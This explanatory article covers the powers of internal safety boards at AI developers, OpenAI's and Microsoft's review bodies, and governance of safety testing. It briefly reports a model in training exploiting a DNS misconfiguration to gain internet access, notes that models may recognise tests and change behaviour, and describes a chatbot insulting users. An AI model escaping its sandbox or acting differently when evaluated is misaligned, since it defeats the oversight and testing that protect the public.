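# Internal safety boards at AI developers and their power to require safety testing

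## What an internal safety board is and where its authority comes from

An internal safety board is a standing body inside an AI developer that reviews the safety of the company's models. Some boards consist of employees, others of company directors. Their members read test results, judge whether a model could do serious harm, and give an opinion on whether the company should go ahead with it. At one company the chief executive may ignore that opinion, while at another the board can hold back a product. Such boards work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models.

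### From training to public release

A frontier model begins with pretraining, a long computing run in which it learns patterns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test before training ends. The company then lets its own staff use the model, and later opens it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, follows the same order, from research to internal deployment to external deployment.

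Internal deployment carries risks of its own. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of that statement from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, OpenAI's staff can give a model at this stage access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which increases the risk. A safety board that reviews only public releases therefore examines a model after it has already been used inside the company.

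A safety test, also called an evaluation, is a structured trial of what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Most large developers set out their tests in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds of test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment and sets in advance the scores that indicate a possible problem. "Deep dives" check those results by slower means, such as experts attacking the model, laboratory studies in biology, or assessments by outside organisations. The results go to reviewers in a written report, and a second report covers the safeguards. A model that reaches the level OpenAI calls High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the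 higher level, Critical, also needs them during development.

Most disagreements over timing are likely to concern slower tests, such as laboratory studies, which often don't fit into a launch schedule the way automated tests do. Testing also has no natural end point. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that the company cannot put a model in every possible environment and has to rely on proxies, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Because there is nearly always a reasonable case for one more test, someone needs the authority to decide when testing is sufficient.

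There are four main points at which a board could step in, and recent events supply examples for most of them.

Safety requirements can apply as early as training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This documentation would be based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. IT之家 reports that in the same month, a model in training exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

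Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report of 30 November 2026 in The Straits Times. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Public release is the most familiar point. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to the same report. OpenAI took a different precaution with its Astra model in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a plan for government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking abilities before deployment. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

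A board can also act after release, but by then customers have the model, and the board can only seek to restrict or withdraw it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing during training, before deployment and after deployment among the elements the policies share.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's delays himself. A chief executive who wants to slow down can do so without a safety board, so the board's powers matter when its members want to wait and management does not.

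### Who advises, who decides and who oversees

Three bodies usually have a part in such a decision. A staff review group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. Management, meaning the chief executive and the executives who report to them, decides. A committee of the company's board of directors oversees management. At OpenAI, the staff group is the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee is the Safety and Security Committee.

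Employees and directors have opposite strengths. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that people inside a company get information more easily and better understand how it works. They also find it harder to argue openly against a commercial goal, and they have less protection if they recommend something unwelcome. Directors can question the chief executive and, acting as a board, replace them, but many directors work part-time and rely on information from the managers they oversee.

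*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies the Three Lines Model, an older scheme from corporate governance, to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists who support, monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board of directors independently of senior management. A staff review group that answers to the chief executive belongs to the second line, however sceptical its members are. Directors who hear only from such a group see risk largely as management's own specialists present it. Internal audit doesn't guarantee directors an independent view either, because senior managers can capture internal auditors too, as Schuett acknowledges.

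### Three sources of authority

The source of a safety board's authority is a better guide to its power than the board's place on the organisation chart. The three main sources are delegation by management, company law, and statute.

A staff group's authority is most often delegated. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and many other large American companies, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. The bylaws or the board's resolutions set the duties of officers such as the chief executive. The chief executive delegates some authority to a staff group and can take it back. As a result, Schuett and colleagues write, senior management or the directors can disband an internal board at their discretion, and nobody can enforce its decisions.

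Such a group still has some leverage, because its members can make their views public or resign, and other employees can threaten to leave. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. That board was external, so its members had no jobs at Axon to lose. The resignations also effectively ended the board, which is a drawback of using resignation to influence a company. A chief executive may follow a staff group's advice for years, and many launches will never put the two in conflict.

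An internal safety board can hold corporate authority if it is a committee of directors. Section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (Delaware Code, *§ 141. Board of directors*) allows a board to set up a committee of one or more directors. The committee can exercise all the board's powers in managing the business, within limits set by a board resolution or the company's bylaws. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching text, describes this as permission to delegate almost all of the board's authority. If the resolution empowers a safety committee to hold back a release, the committee's decision binds the chief executive just as a decision of the whole board would.

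Under this wording, only directors can be members, so an employee or outside scientist who is not a director may advise the committee but cannot vote. The resolution or bylaw also determines how much power the committee has. A committee assigned to "review" safety practices may have no right to stop anything, whatever its name.

The full board also stays in charge. An opinion from the Delaware Courts places ultimate responsibility for managing a corporation on its board of directors, and *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, an incorporation firm's guide, notes that the wider board can overrule an executive committee's actions. Section 141 has no express clause on dissolving a committee, but a board that created one by resolution can ordinarily pass another resolution to narrow its powers or end it. This is harder if the committee's powers are in the bylaws, because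 the company then has to amend them. The certificate of incorporation, a company's founding document, can go further and assign some of the board's powers to other people. Shareholders can in most cases remove directors by majority vote.

Outside agreements can strengthen the authority a company gives its safety board. OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, attributes the committee's power to halt releases to agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Directors who weakened such a committee would have to answer to public officials as well as to one another.

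A committee has statutory authority when a law requires the company to have it and sets out what it may do. Only the legislature can then abolish it, so management, directors and shareholders cannot close it down after an inconvenient decision. The clearest examples are joint workplace health and safety committees, which have both employer and worker members, such as those in Norway that can order measurements. A statute does not ensure that members are brave or well informed, and a company may still withhold information from the committee if the law allows it.

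### Four questions to ask of any safety board

The same four questions bring out the differences between boards with similar names:

1. Who sits on the board, and who appoints them?
2. Can the board require a test that management does not want?
3. Can it delay a release or internal use until some condition is met?
4. Who can override its decision, and can anyone appeal?

A board with strong powers may never use them if the chief executive picks its members and can drop them the next year. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board is more independent when it chooses its own later members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member for the substance of a decision. They also discuss who may call a meeting. A board that can meet only at the company's request cannot respond properly to an emergency.

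A board's power to require tests is formally separate from its power to delay a release. A board might have the right to a three-week test but no right to keep the product off the market while the test runs. In practice, requiring tests can also delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice. Not For Private Gain also quotes Kolter as saying that requests for more data had ended up delaying a model "many other times".

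An override is a decision by a higher body to set aside what the safety board decided or recommended. The higher body acts on its own authority and, unless a rule requires it, does not have to hear the safety board or give reasons. A chief executive can override an advisory group by not answering its memo. Companies can put conditions on overrides. For an external board whose decisions bind the company by contract, one option from Schuett and colleagues is to let the company's directors overrule it only if they reach the same voting majority as that board did. An appeal is a defined procedure by which someone who disagrees with a decision has another body review it. The procedure sets who may appeal, who hears the appeal and how soon, and what happens to the product in the meantime.

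### An invented example: three weeks or Friday

Suppose a developer has finished a new coding model and plans to launch it on Friday. In automated tests, it scored just below the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. On Monday, the safety board asks for a three-week test in which outside specialists try to get the model to break into well-defended networks. The product head objects that the scores are below the threshold, the company has given customers a launch date, and a competitor is about to launch.

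If the board is an advisory staff group, it and the product head each send a recommendation to the chief executive. The rules allow the chief executive to order the test and wait, launch on Friday and test afterwards, or launch and skip the test. The group can record its disagreement and perhaps alert a director, but it cannot appeal the decision. If the chief executive launches first and tests later, the public will have had the model for three weeks by the time the specialists report their findings. The company can then restrict the model if it runs only on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall copies if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work.

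Now suppose the safety board is a committee of three directors, and a resolution lets it require tests and delay a release until it has seen the results. It meets by video on Tuesday and votes two to one for the test, so the chief executive has to hold the launch. The product head's remaining hope is that the full board will override the committee. Say the full board has nine directors and its bylaws follow the default rules in section 141. Five directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so an override takes five votes if everybody attends and three if only five do. Directors can also act without a meeting, but only if all of them consent in writing. The two who voted for the test can therefore block a quick decision by email and force a meeting, though it may take place by telephone. If the full board meets on Thursday and sides with the product head, the model launches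 on Friday after all, but only after a majority of the directors present has voted, on the record, to release it before a test that their own committee wanted.

In the third version, a statute creates the committee, gives it the power to require a test and hold back the release, and lets the company appeal to a public inspectorate. Neither the chief executive nor a unanimous vote of the directors can override the committee. The company has to persuade the inspectorate, perhaps by showing that an earlier test already covers the risk or that ten days would be enough. The appeal also protects the product head, because an outsider can correct the committee if it is wrong. Whether the model launches on Friday depends on whether the committee's order stands during an appeal, which is set by a clause that is easy to overlook. If the order stands, the model waits. If filing an appeal suspends the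 order, the company can file on Thursday and launch the next morning, and the inspectorate will be ruling on a model that is already in use.

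## The Deployment Safety Board of OpenAI and Microsoft

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft whose task was to approve powerful models before either company deployed them. In 2022, Microsoft deployed one such model to users in India before the board had approved it. On another occasion, OpenAI's chief executive told its chief technology officer that a model did not have to go to the board. The board therefore could not count on knowing about a model, its test scores and its launch date, as the safety board did in every version of the coding-model example.

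### What needed the board's approval

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019. It supplies computing power and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine. A model can therefore reach the public through either company, which is a reason to have a joint board.

Both companies described the board in papers for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in the autumn of 2023. According to Microsoft (2023), the board's processes dated to 2021. The companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its later use in a product. Staff at both companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Where they thought it appropriate, they included results from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and from outside evaluations. The board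 then reviewed these documents. Afterwards, Microsoft separately reviewed the model inside the finished product, where it could add further safeguards and measure their effect. By October 2023, several frontier models, including GPT-4, had been through the joint process.

Microsoft called this a review, but OpenAI wrote in its paper for the summit that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". On that wording, the board did more than advise, and its authority covered both companies' releases. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the board in nearly the same terms in a July 2024 letter to five US senators.

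Much else about the board does not appear to be public, including who its members were, how they voted, what happened if the two companies disagreed, whether the board could order further tests, and who could override it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August 2024. In the letter, which Senator Warren's office (2024) published, they asked what the threshold was and how the board reached decisions. They also requested a flowchart of OpenAI's safety review before deployment, showing who could veto a release and in what circumstances somebody could overrule them.

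The board's legal basis is also uncertain. Because two companies share it, it presumably rests on an agreement between them rather than on either company's bylaws. If so, a company that ignored the board would be breaking its agreement with the other, which would then have to decide whether to object.

Another difficulty with the design was that somebody had to estimate a model's capabilities before the board saw it. A model went to the board if its capabilities were above a threshold, but Microsoft listed "model capability discovery" as part of the review itself. The people who had built the model or wanted to launch it probably made the first estimate. It would have been obvious that a model as large as GPT-4 was above the threshold, but much less obvious whether a modified version of an approved model, or a new feature built on one, was too.

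### The Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of Bing in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Under the rule as OpenAI later stated it, Microsoft needed that approval unless a trial with real users did not count as deployment. The companies' published wording dates from 2023, so the rule in force during the test may have differed in detail.

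Microsoft bypassed the board. The fullest account is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary of it, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. The users did not know which model they were talking to.

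Semafor found complaints on a Microsoft forum from people who had used the chatbot in India. It had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another wanted Microsoft to remove it or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied seemed unsure what the complaint was about. Fortune (2023) reported that in February 2023, when American users were running into similar behaviour, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, drew attention to one such post from November 2022. Microsoft said at the time that its chat tests in India had used "earlier models". The complaints show that Microsoft was testing a badly behaved chatbot on the public, but they do not by themselves establish that it used GPT-4.

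According to Madhyamam's summary, Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about the test informally, after Altman had not mentioned it in a directors' meeting. If nobody had told her, the directors might have gone on believing that the joint board was reviewing every major deployment.

The allegation became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told The New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Kokotajlo was then helping to organise a group of current and former employees who accused OpenAI of recklessness. The technology newsletter Platformer was not very impressed. Its article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* presents the Bing episode as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, followed by Microsoft's denial.

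By 8 August, when Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman, Microsoft had reversed its denial and admitted that it used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval. So the central fact no longer depends on a former employee's belief or on anonymous sources. Details such as OpenAI's advice against the test and Altman's silence still depend on press reporting.

OpenAI's treatment of safety reviews became part of the argument in the trial of Musk v. Altman, where witnesses gave sworn evidence in May 2026. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, had sued, alleging that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until the company disbanded it in 2024, testified on 7 May. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), Campbell cited the India test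 as an example of OpenAI's move from research towards products. McCauley testified about her concerns over Altman's openness with the directors.

Campbell thought the model itself posed little risk, and was concerned instead about the precedent the test set. This reading is sensible. A rude chatbot in a search engine is a minor harm, and GPT-4 is a weak model by 2026 standards. But a company learns whether people will follow its review process mainly from ordinary cases where little is at stake. If a partner can skip the review when it is inconvenient and the model is probably harmless, the process depends on the partner's own judgement of what is harmless, which the board existed to check.

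In Microsoft's defense, a small trial with real users is one way to discover how a model behaves, and the company's paper for the summit lists the gradual release of Bing's chatbot among its safety measures. A board that treated every trial as a full launch could make it slower to gather evidence. That is a reason to give the board a quick procedure for small trials, but it doesn't justify leaving the board uninformed about this one.

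Little seems to have changed as a direct result. Microsoft opened the new Bing to users in the United States in February 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft had the model and evidently felt free to go ahead despite the warning. In August 2024, Warren and Trahan were still asking whether OpenAI had changed its review process since the India test. Kwon's letter to the other senators, sent a week earlier, had offered only a general assurance that OpenAI was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

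### The GPT-4 features that Toner asked about

The second episode took place inside OpenAI. Management had told the board of directors that a number of GPT-4 features had passed safety review. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist who sat on the board with McCauley, asked for the documents and found that some of those features had not been approved.

The rule here is harder to state than in the Indian case. The companies' published descriptions refer to models above a threshold and do not mention features. But a feature can change what a model can do, who can use it, or what they can use it for, without changing the underlying model. Management evidently accepted that the features needed approval, since it told the directors they had it. Toner's discovery does not show whether someone set out to avoid a review or lost track of which items had been through one. This account comes from press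 reporting. Toner was also a witness in the 2026 trial (Fortune, 2026).

The episode supports the worry that directors depend on the managers they oversee. The directors knew about the features but were falsely told that somebody else had already checked them. A director who hears that a specialist board has approved something will usually move on to the next item, and most would feel awkward asking for proof. Toner's request worked because the reviews left written records and she was entitled to see them as a director. An employee who doubted the same statement might have had no way to check it.

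Altman's dismissal is difficult to separate from the wider breakdown between him and the directors. In November 2023 they removed him, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Their statement did not refer to GPT-4 features or to India. When The Verge later asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, he replied, "That will be a better question for them." Altman returned within days of his dismissal, and within weeks three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats, including Toner and McCauley. Those who left included the directors who had tried hardest to check management's account of safety reviews.

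### The model that was supposedly exempt

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described the third episode under oath in a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* for The Verge, reports that Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new GPT model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She then checked with Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. Murati testified that Kwon's account did not match what Altman had told her. To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the board.

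A lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she answered no. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported the same answer and added that Musk, who brought the case, runs his own AI company.

Murati knew first-hand what each man told her, so her testimony is good evidence that the two accounts differed. She may not have been present when Altman spoke to the lawyers, if he did, and he might have misunderstood them or taken a tentative remark for a ruling. Because she testified under oath, her account carries more weight than an anonymous quotation in a magazine, but it does not settle what Altman intended. Murati also had reasons to lean for or against Altman. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, and she resented what she saw as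 his habit of undermining her. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, in Khaleej Times, quotes her describing him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she told the court that her criticism was "completely management related", and she faulted the directors for how they dismissed him.

Altman testified the following week. OpenAI's general answer to the lawsuit was that Musk mainly wanted to damage a leading competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may well have been his motive, but it doesn't affect whether Altman misreported the lawyers' view.

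This was the only one of the three episodes in which the board reviewed the model beforehand. The review happened because one executive was suspicious enough to make a second enquiry and senior enough to act on the answer. A more junior employee, told by the chief executive that the lawyers had cleared the matter, would probably not have enquired further.

### Who decides what goes to the board

As far as is known, nobody in these episodes asked the Deployment Safety Board for approval, was refused, and went ahead anyway. The board's formal power to refuse was never tested, because somebody had already decided or assumed that the board did not need to be involved. A safety board cannot require tests on a model it never sees or delay a release it hears about afterwards. Its power therefore depends first on who decides what it reviews, and then on who its members are and what they may order.

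At OpenAI and Microsoft, whoever was closest to the launch seems to have decided whether a model had to go to the board. Microsoft decided for itself in India. According to Murati, OpenAI's chief executive passed on a supposed legal opinion, which would have been enough if she had accepted it. Lawyers can say whether an agreement covers a given model, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the model might be dangerous, which is the reason for sending it to the board.

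An exemption is also easier to obtain than an override, and it becomes more tempting as the safety committee's veto gets stronger. In the earlier example, the directors could overrule the committee only by a recorded majority vote. But if the product head describes the coding model as a minor update to one the committee has already approved, and the rules leave minor updates to the product team, the model launches on Friday without a vote or stated reasons. The committee may not find out for weeks.

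Companies can narrow the gap with simple measures. They can specify in advance which changes to an approved model require a new review, and whether a trial with real users counts as a deployment. OpenAI has since put more of this in writing for its Safety Advisory Group. Companies can also let the safety board call in any model for review on its own initiative, but this power is of little use unless the board has a current list of the models that staff and customers are using. They can require anyone who grants an exemption to do so in writing and send the board a copy. Had OpenAI done this, Murati could have asked to see the legal department's determination and learned that there was none.

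Developers change their models constantly, and a board that had to approve every change would either delay harmless work or start approving changes without reading them. Someone has to choose which changes the board reviews, and whoever does so will sometimes be wrong. The board can make this choice itself by having a member or a small staff look briefly at every change and pass on those that seem serious. It would still make mistakes, but the people with a launch date to meet would not decide whether their own work was checked.

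## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Safety and Security Committee: the written powers

OpenAI has since put in writing who decides which of its models need a safety review. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This staff group also assesses test results and recommends what to do, but the chief executive can reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, can halt a release even if the chief executive and the advisory group both want to go ahead. OpenAI explicitly confirmed that power in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring.

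### How the two bodies took shape

OpenAI described the advisory group in December 2023, weeks after Altman's dismissal and return. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a technical team tested models, the advisory group weighed the evidence, and the chief executive or a designee made the decision. The board of directors could reverse that decision or order a different course, but only as a full board, because it had no safety committee yet.

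OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Its first members were four directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five employees, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security (OpenAI, 2024). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June when he became a director. The committee had 90 days to examine the company's safety processes, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to oversee decisions that the Preparedness Framework had assigned to him, and several of the employees were reviewing processes they ran.

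In September 2024 the board turned this body into an oversight committee without Altman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Nakasone, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

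The announcement did not make clear whether "along with the full board" meant that the committee and the board each held the power to delay, or that the committee could only propose a delay and needed the board's agreement.

### The procedure now in force

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, and that version still appears to be current. In May 2026 the company issued a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under Californian and European law and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment governance. On issuing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but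 no new version seems to have followed.

A deployment needs review if it could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability and no existing safeguards report addresses the risks of that level. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The procedure is not meant for lesser harms, such as a chatbot insulting its users, although the model behind that chatbot may still need review.

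OpenAI gives four examples of what the procedure covers:

- every frontier model that the company plans to release
- agents that substantially advance the frontier, including significant ones that only staff use
- significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as major new features or publication of its weights, if they make the earlier reports out of date
- small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on the output of larger ones) that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

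Most of what got past the Deployment Safety Board would have been caught if the people involved had followed these examples. The advisory group makes the final decision in ambiguous cases, so a chief executive who wanted an exemption could not properly rely on a remark from the legal department. However, someone still has to bring the case to the group.

For a covered model, the group receives a written report on the test results and, if the model needs safeguards, a safeguards report. The safeguards report describes the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group can ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence.

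The group's options are then limited. On capabilities, it can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not and recommend no further action, or recommend a deep dive, the slower kind of testing. On safeguards, it can recommend deployment, request further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable for a company that releases models often, but it discourages a three-week test more than a quick fix.

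The group also considers what other companies have released. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The product head in the earlier example could not use this clause because the competitor had not yet launched.

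The chief executive, or a designated person, appoints the group's members and its chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed, so a majority of members cannot outvote the chair. OpenAI does not name the members in the framework. Management could decline to reappoint a member who had recommended several unwelcome delays, without having to dismiss them or give a reason.

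Management approves or rejects all of the advisory group's recommendations, makes the "go/no-go" decision on deployment, and can accept any remaining risk. But the framework also makes the group responsible for assessing whether a model at the High level has the safeguards required before release. If the group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive disagrees, each could cite a passage in support. The chief executive has the better case, because OpenAI assigns "all final decisions" to management and the introduction expressly allows it to reject the group's advice.

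The group also cannot delay a decision by withholding its opinion. Management may decide without that opinion, since OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The 2023 version already contained this clause. It protects the company from a group that never finishes its work, but it also means that a request for more testing delays a launch only if management allows it.

Management has to account for its decisions in some ways. OpenAI promises to keep a record of the reports and the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major deployments, the company also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact them. It does not specifically promise to disclose that the advisory group recommended something else.

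The committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from management. The framework leaves the power to reverse a decision with the board. Directors had a stronger position on paper in 2023:

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the advisory group | Management, after consulting the board | Management |
| Cases the group sends to management | The chair shares them with the board | No automatic copy to directors |
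| Regular reports | Monthly, to the group, management and the board | No fixed schedule |
| Outside checks on test results | Independent audits, on the group's schedule or at the request of management or the board | Outside testing if OpenAI judges that a deployment warrants it and it is feasible |

These changes matter because directors who receive every case can spot a disputed one, whereas directors who only have a right to ask for documents must first suspect that something is worth asking about, as Helen Toner did with the GPT-4 features. The briefings OpenAI promised in September 2024 partly fill this gap, but they come from management.

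If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, OpenAI can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with management. This fast track does not send the matter to the directors. In 2023 the technical team had an express right to request it, but the current wording is only that "we" can.

The chief executive also has a role in changing the rules. The advisory group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, and management then decides through the standard process. But in September 2024, OpenAI had announced that the committee would approve a new integrated safety framework. It is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework is that document, and so whether management can amend it without the committee's consent.

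Suppose the coding model from the earlier example belonged to OpenAI. It is a frontier model intended for customers, so it needs a review. On Monday the advisory group recommends a three-week deep dive, although the automated scores are below the threshold. The product head complains, and on Tuesday the chief executive rejects the recommendation. Nothing in the framework requires the launch to wait while someone reviews that decision. The directors could reverse it if they hear about it before Friday.

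### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it converted the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares that carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected to the conversion but negotiated conditions instead.

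Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* of 27 October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company that sells the models. It keeps the authority that the nonprofit's board gave it in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. The committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit it. In the example, the committee could therefore stop Friday's launch despite the reassuring scores.

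This wording also resolves most of the doubt about whether "along with the full board" means that the committee needs the board's agreement. OpenAI agreed that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power, with no mention of such a requirement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured, and describes the committee as a "critical decision maker" on safety and security.

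California also obtained a right for the committee that could prove stronger than the power to halt releases. The Foundation and the company were to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. A committee that can only halt releases must object in time to stop one, but if a release needs the committee's approval, management has to wait for it and so has a strong reason to supply the evidence quickly. However, the memorandum also describes the right as "consistent with current practice", and the public doesn't know what that practice was. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the resolution of September 2024, and has not explained which actions it counts as relating to safety and security.

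In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor who studies venture capital, called the nonprofit's oversight of the company unusual and said he expected the committee to play a "pretty active role." The documents allow such a role by giving the committee the authority to halt a release, but they don't require it to use that authority.

The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the company. Kolter has the right to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. He also receives all the information that the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they are sent about safety and security. This should make it harder to withhold information about a launch from the committee. But an observer learns only what the directors learn, so this access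 would not have helped with the GPT-4 test in India.

The company's own directors are also restricted. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, they cannot, at least officially, defend a launch by pointing to revenue when the question is one of safety.

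### What the attorneys general can enforce

The memorandum is a binding agreement, and the Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes about it. If OpenAI moved the committee from the Foundation to the company, refused to sign the approval contract or denied Kolter access to meetings, California could ask the court to enforce the agreement. Neither side can end it alone. The attorney general also reserved all other rights, including the office's existing powers to supervise charities. The attorney general and OpenAI are the only parties, so an employee or a customer has no evident way to enforce the agreement.

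California's right to be consulted about the committee is rather weak. OpenAI must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period and does not require the state's consent. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of some other steps, such as a change in the company's control or mission, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review any of those steps that are material transactions. Delaware's attorney general also receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Notice gives an attorney general time to object or go to court, although a few days may not be enough for either.

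The memorandum does not empower the attorney general to order a safety test or stop a particular model. The state can check that the committee exists, has its powers and gets its information, but a state legal office would struggle to tell whether the committee judged a model correctly. The office can ask about those judgments regularly, because senior people from the company must be available to meet it every quarter, and members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year.

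### Who sits on the committee

Kolter remained chair in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. In that advisory role, he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. The other members OpenAI named in September 2024 were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. A complete list for late 2026 does not appear to be public.

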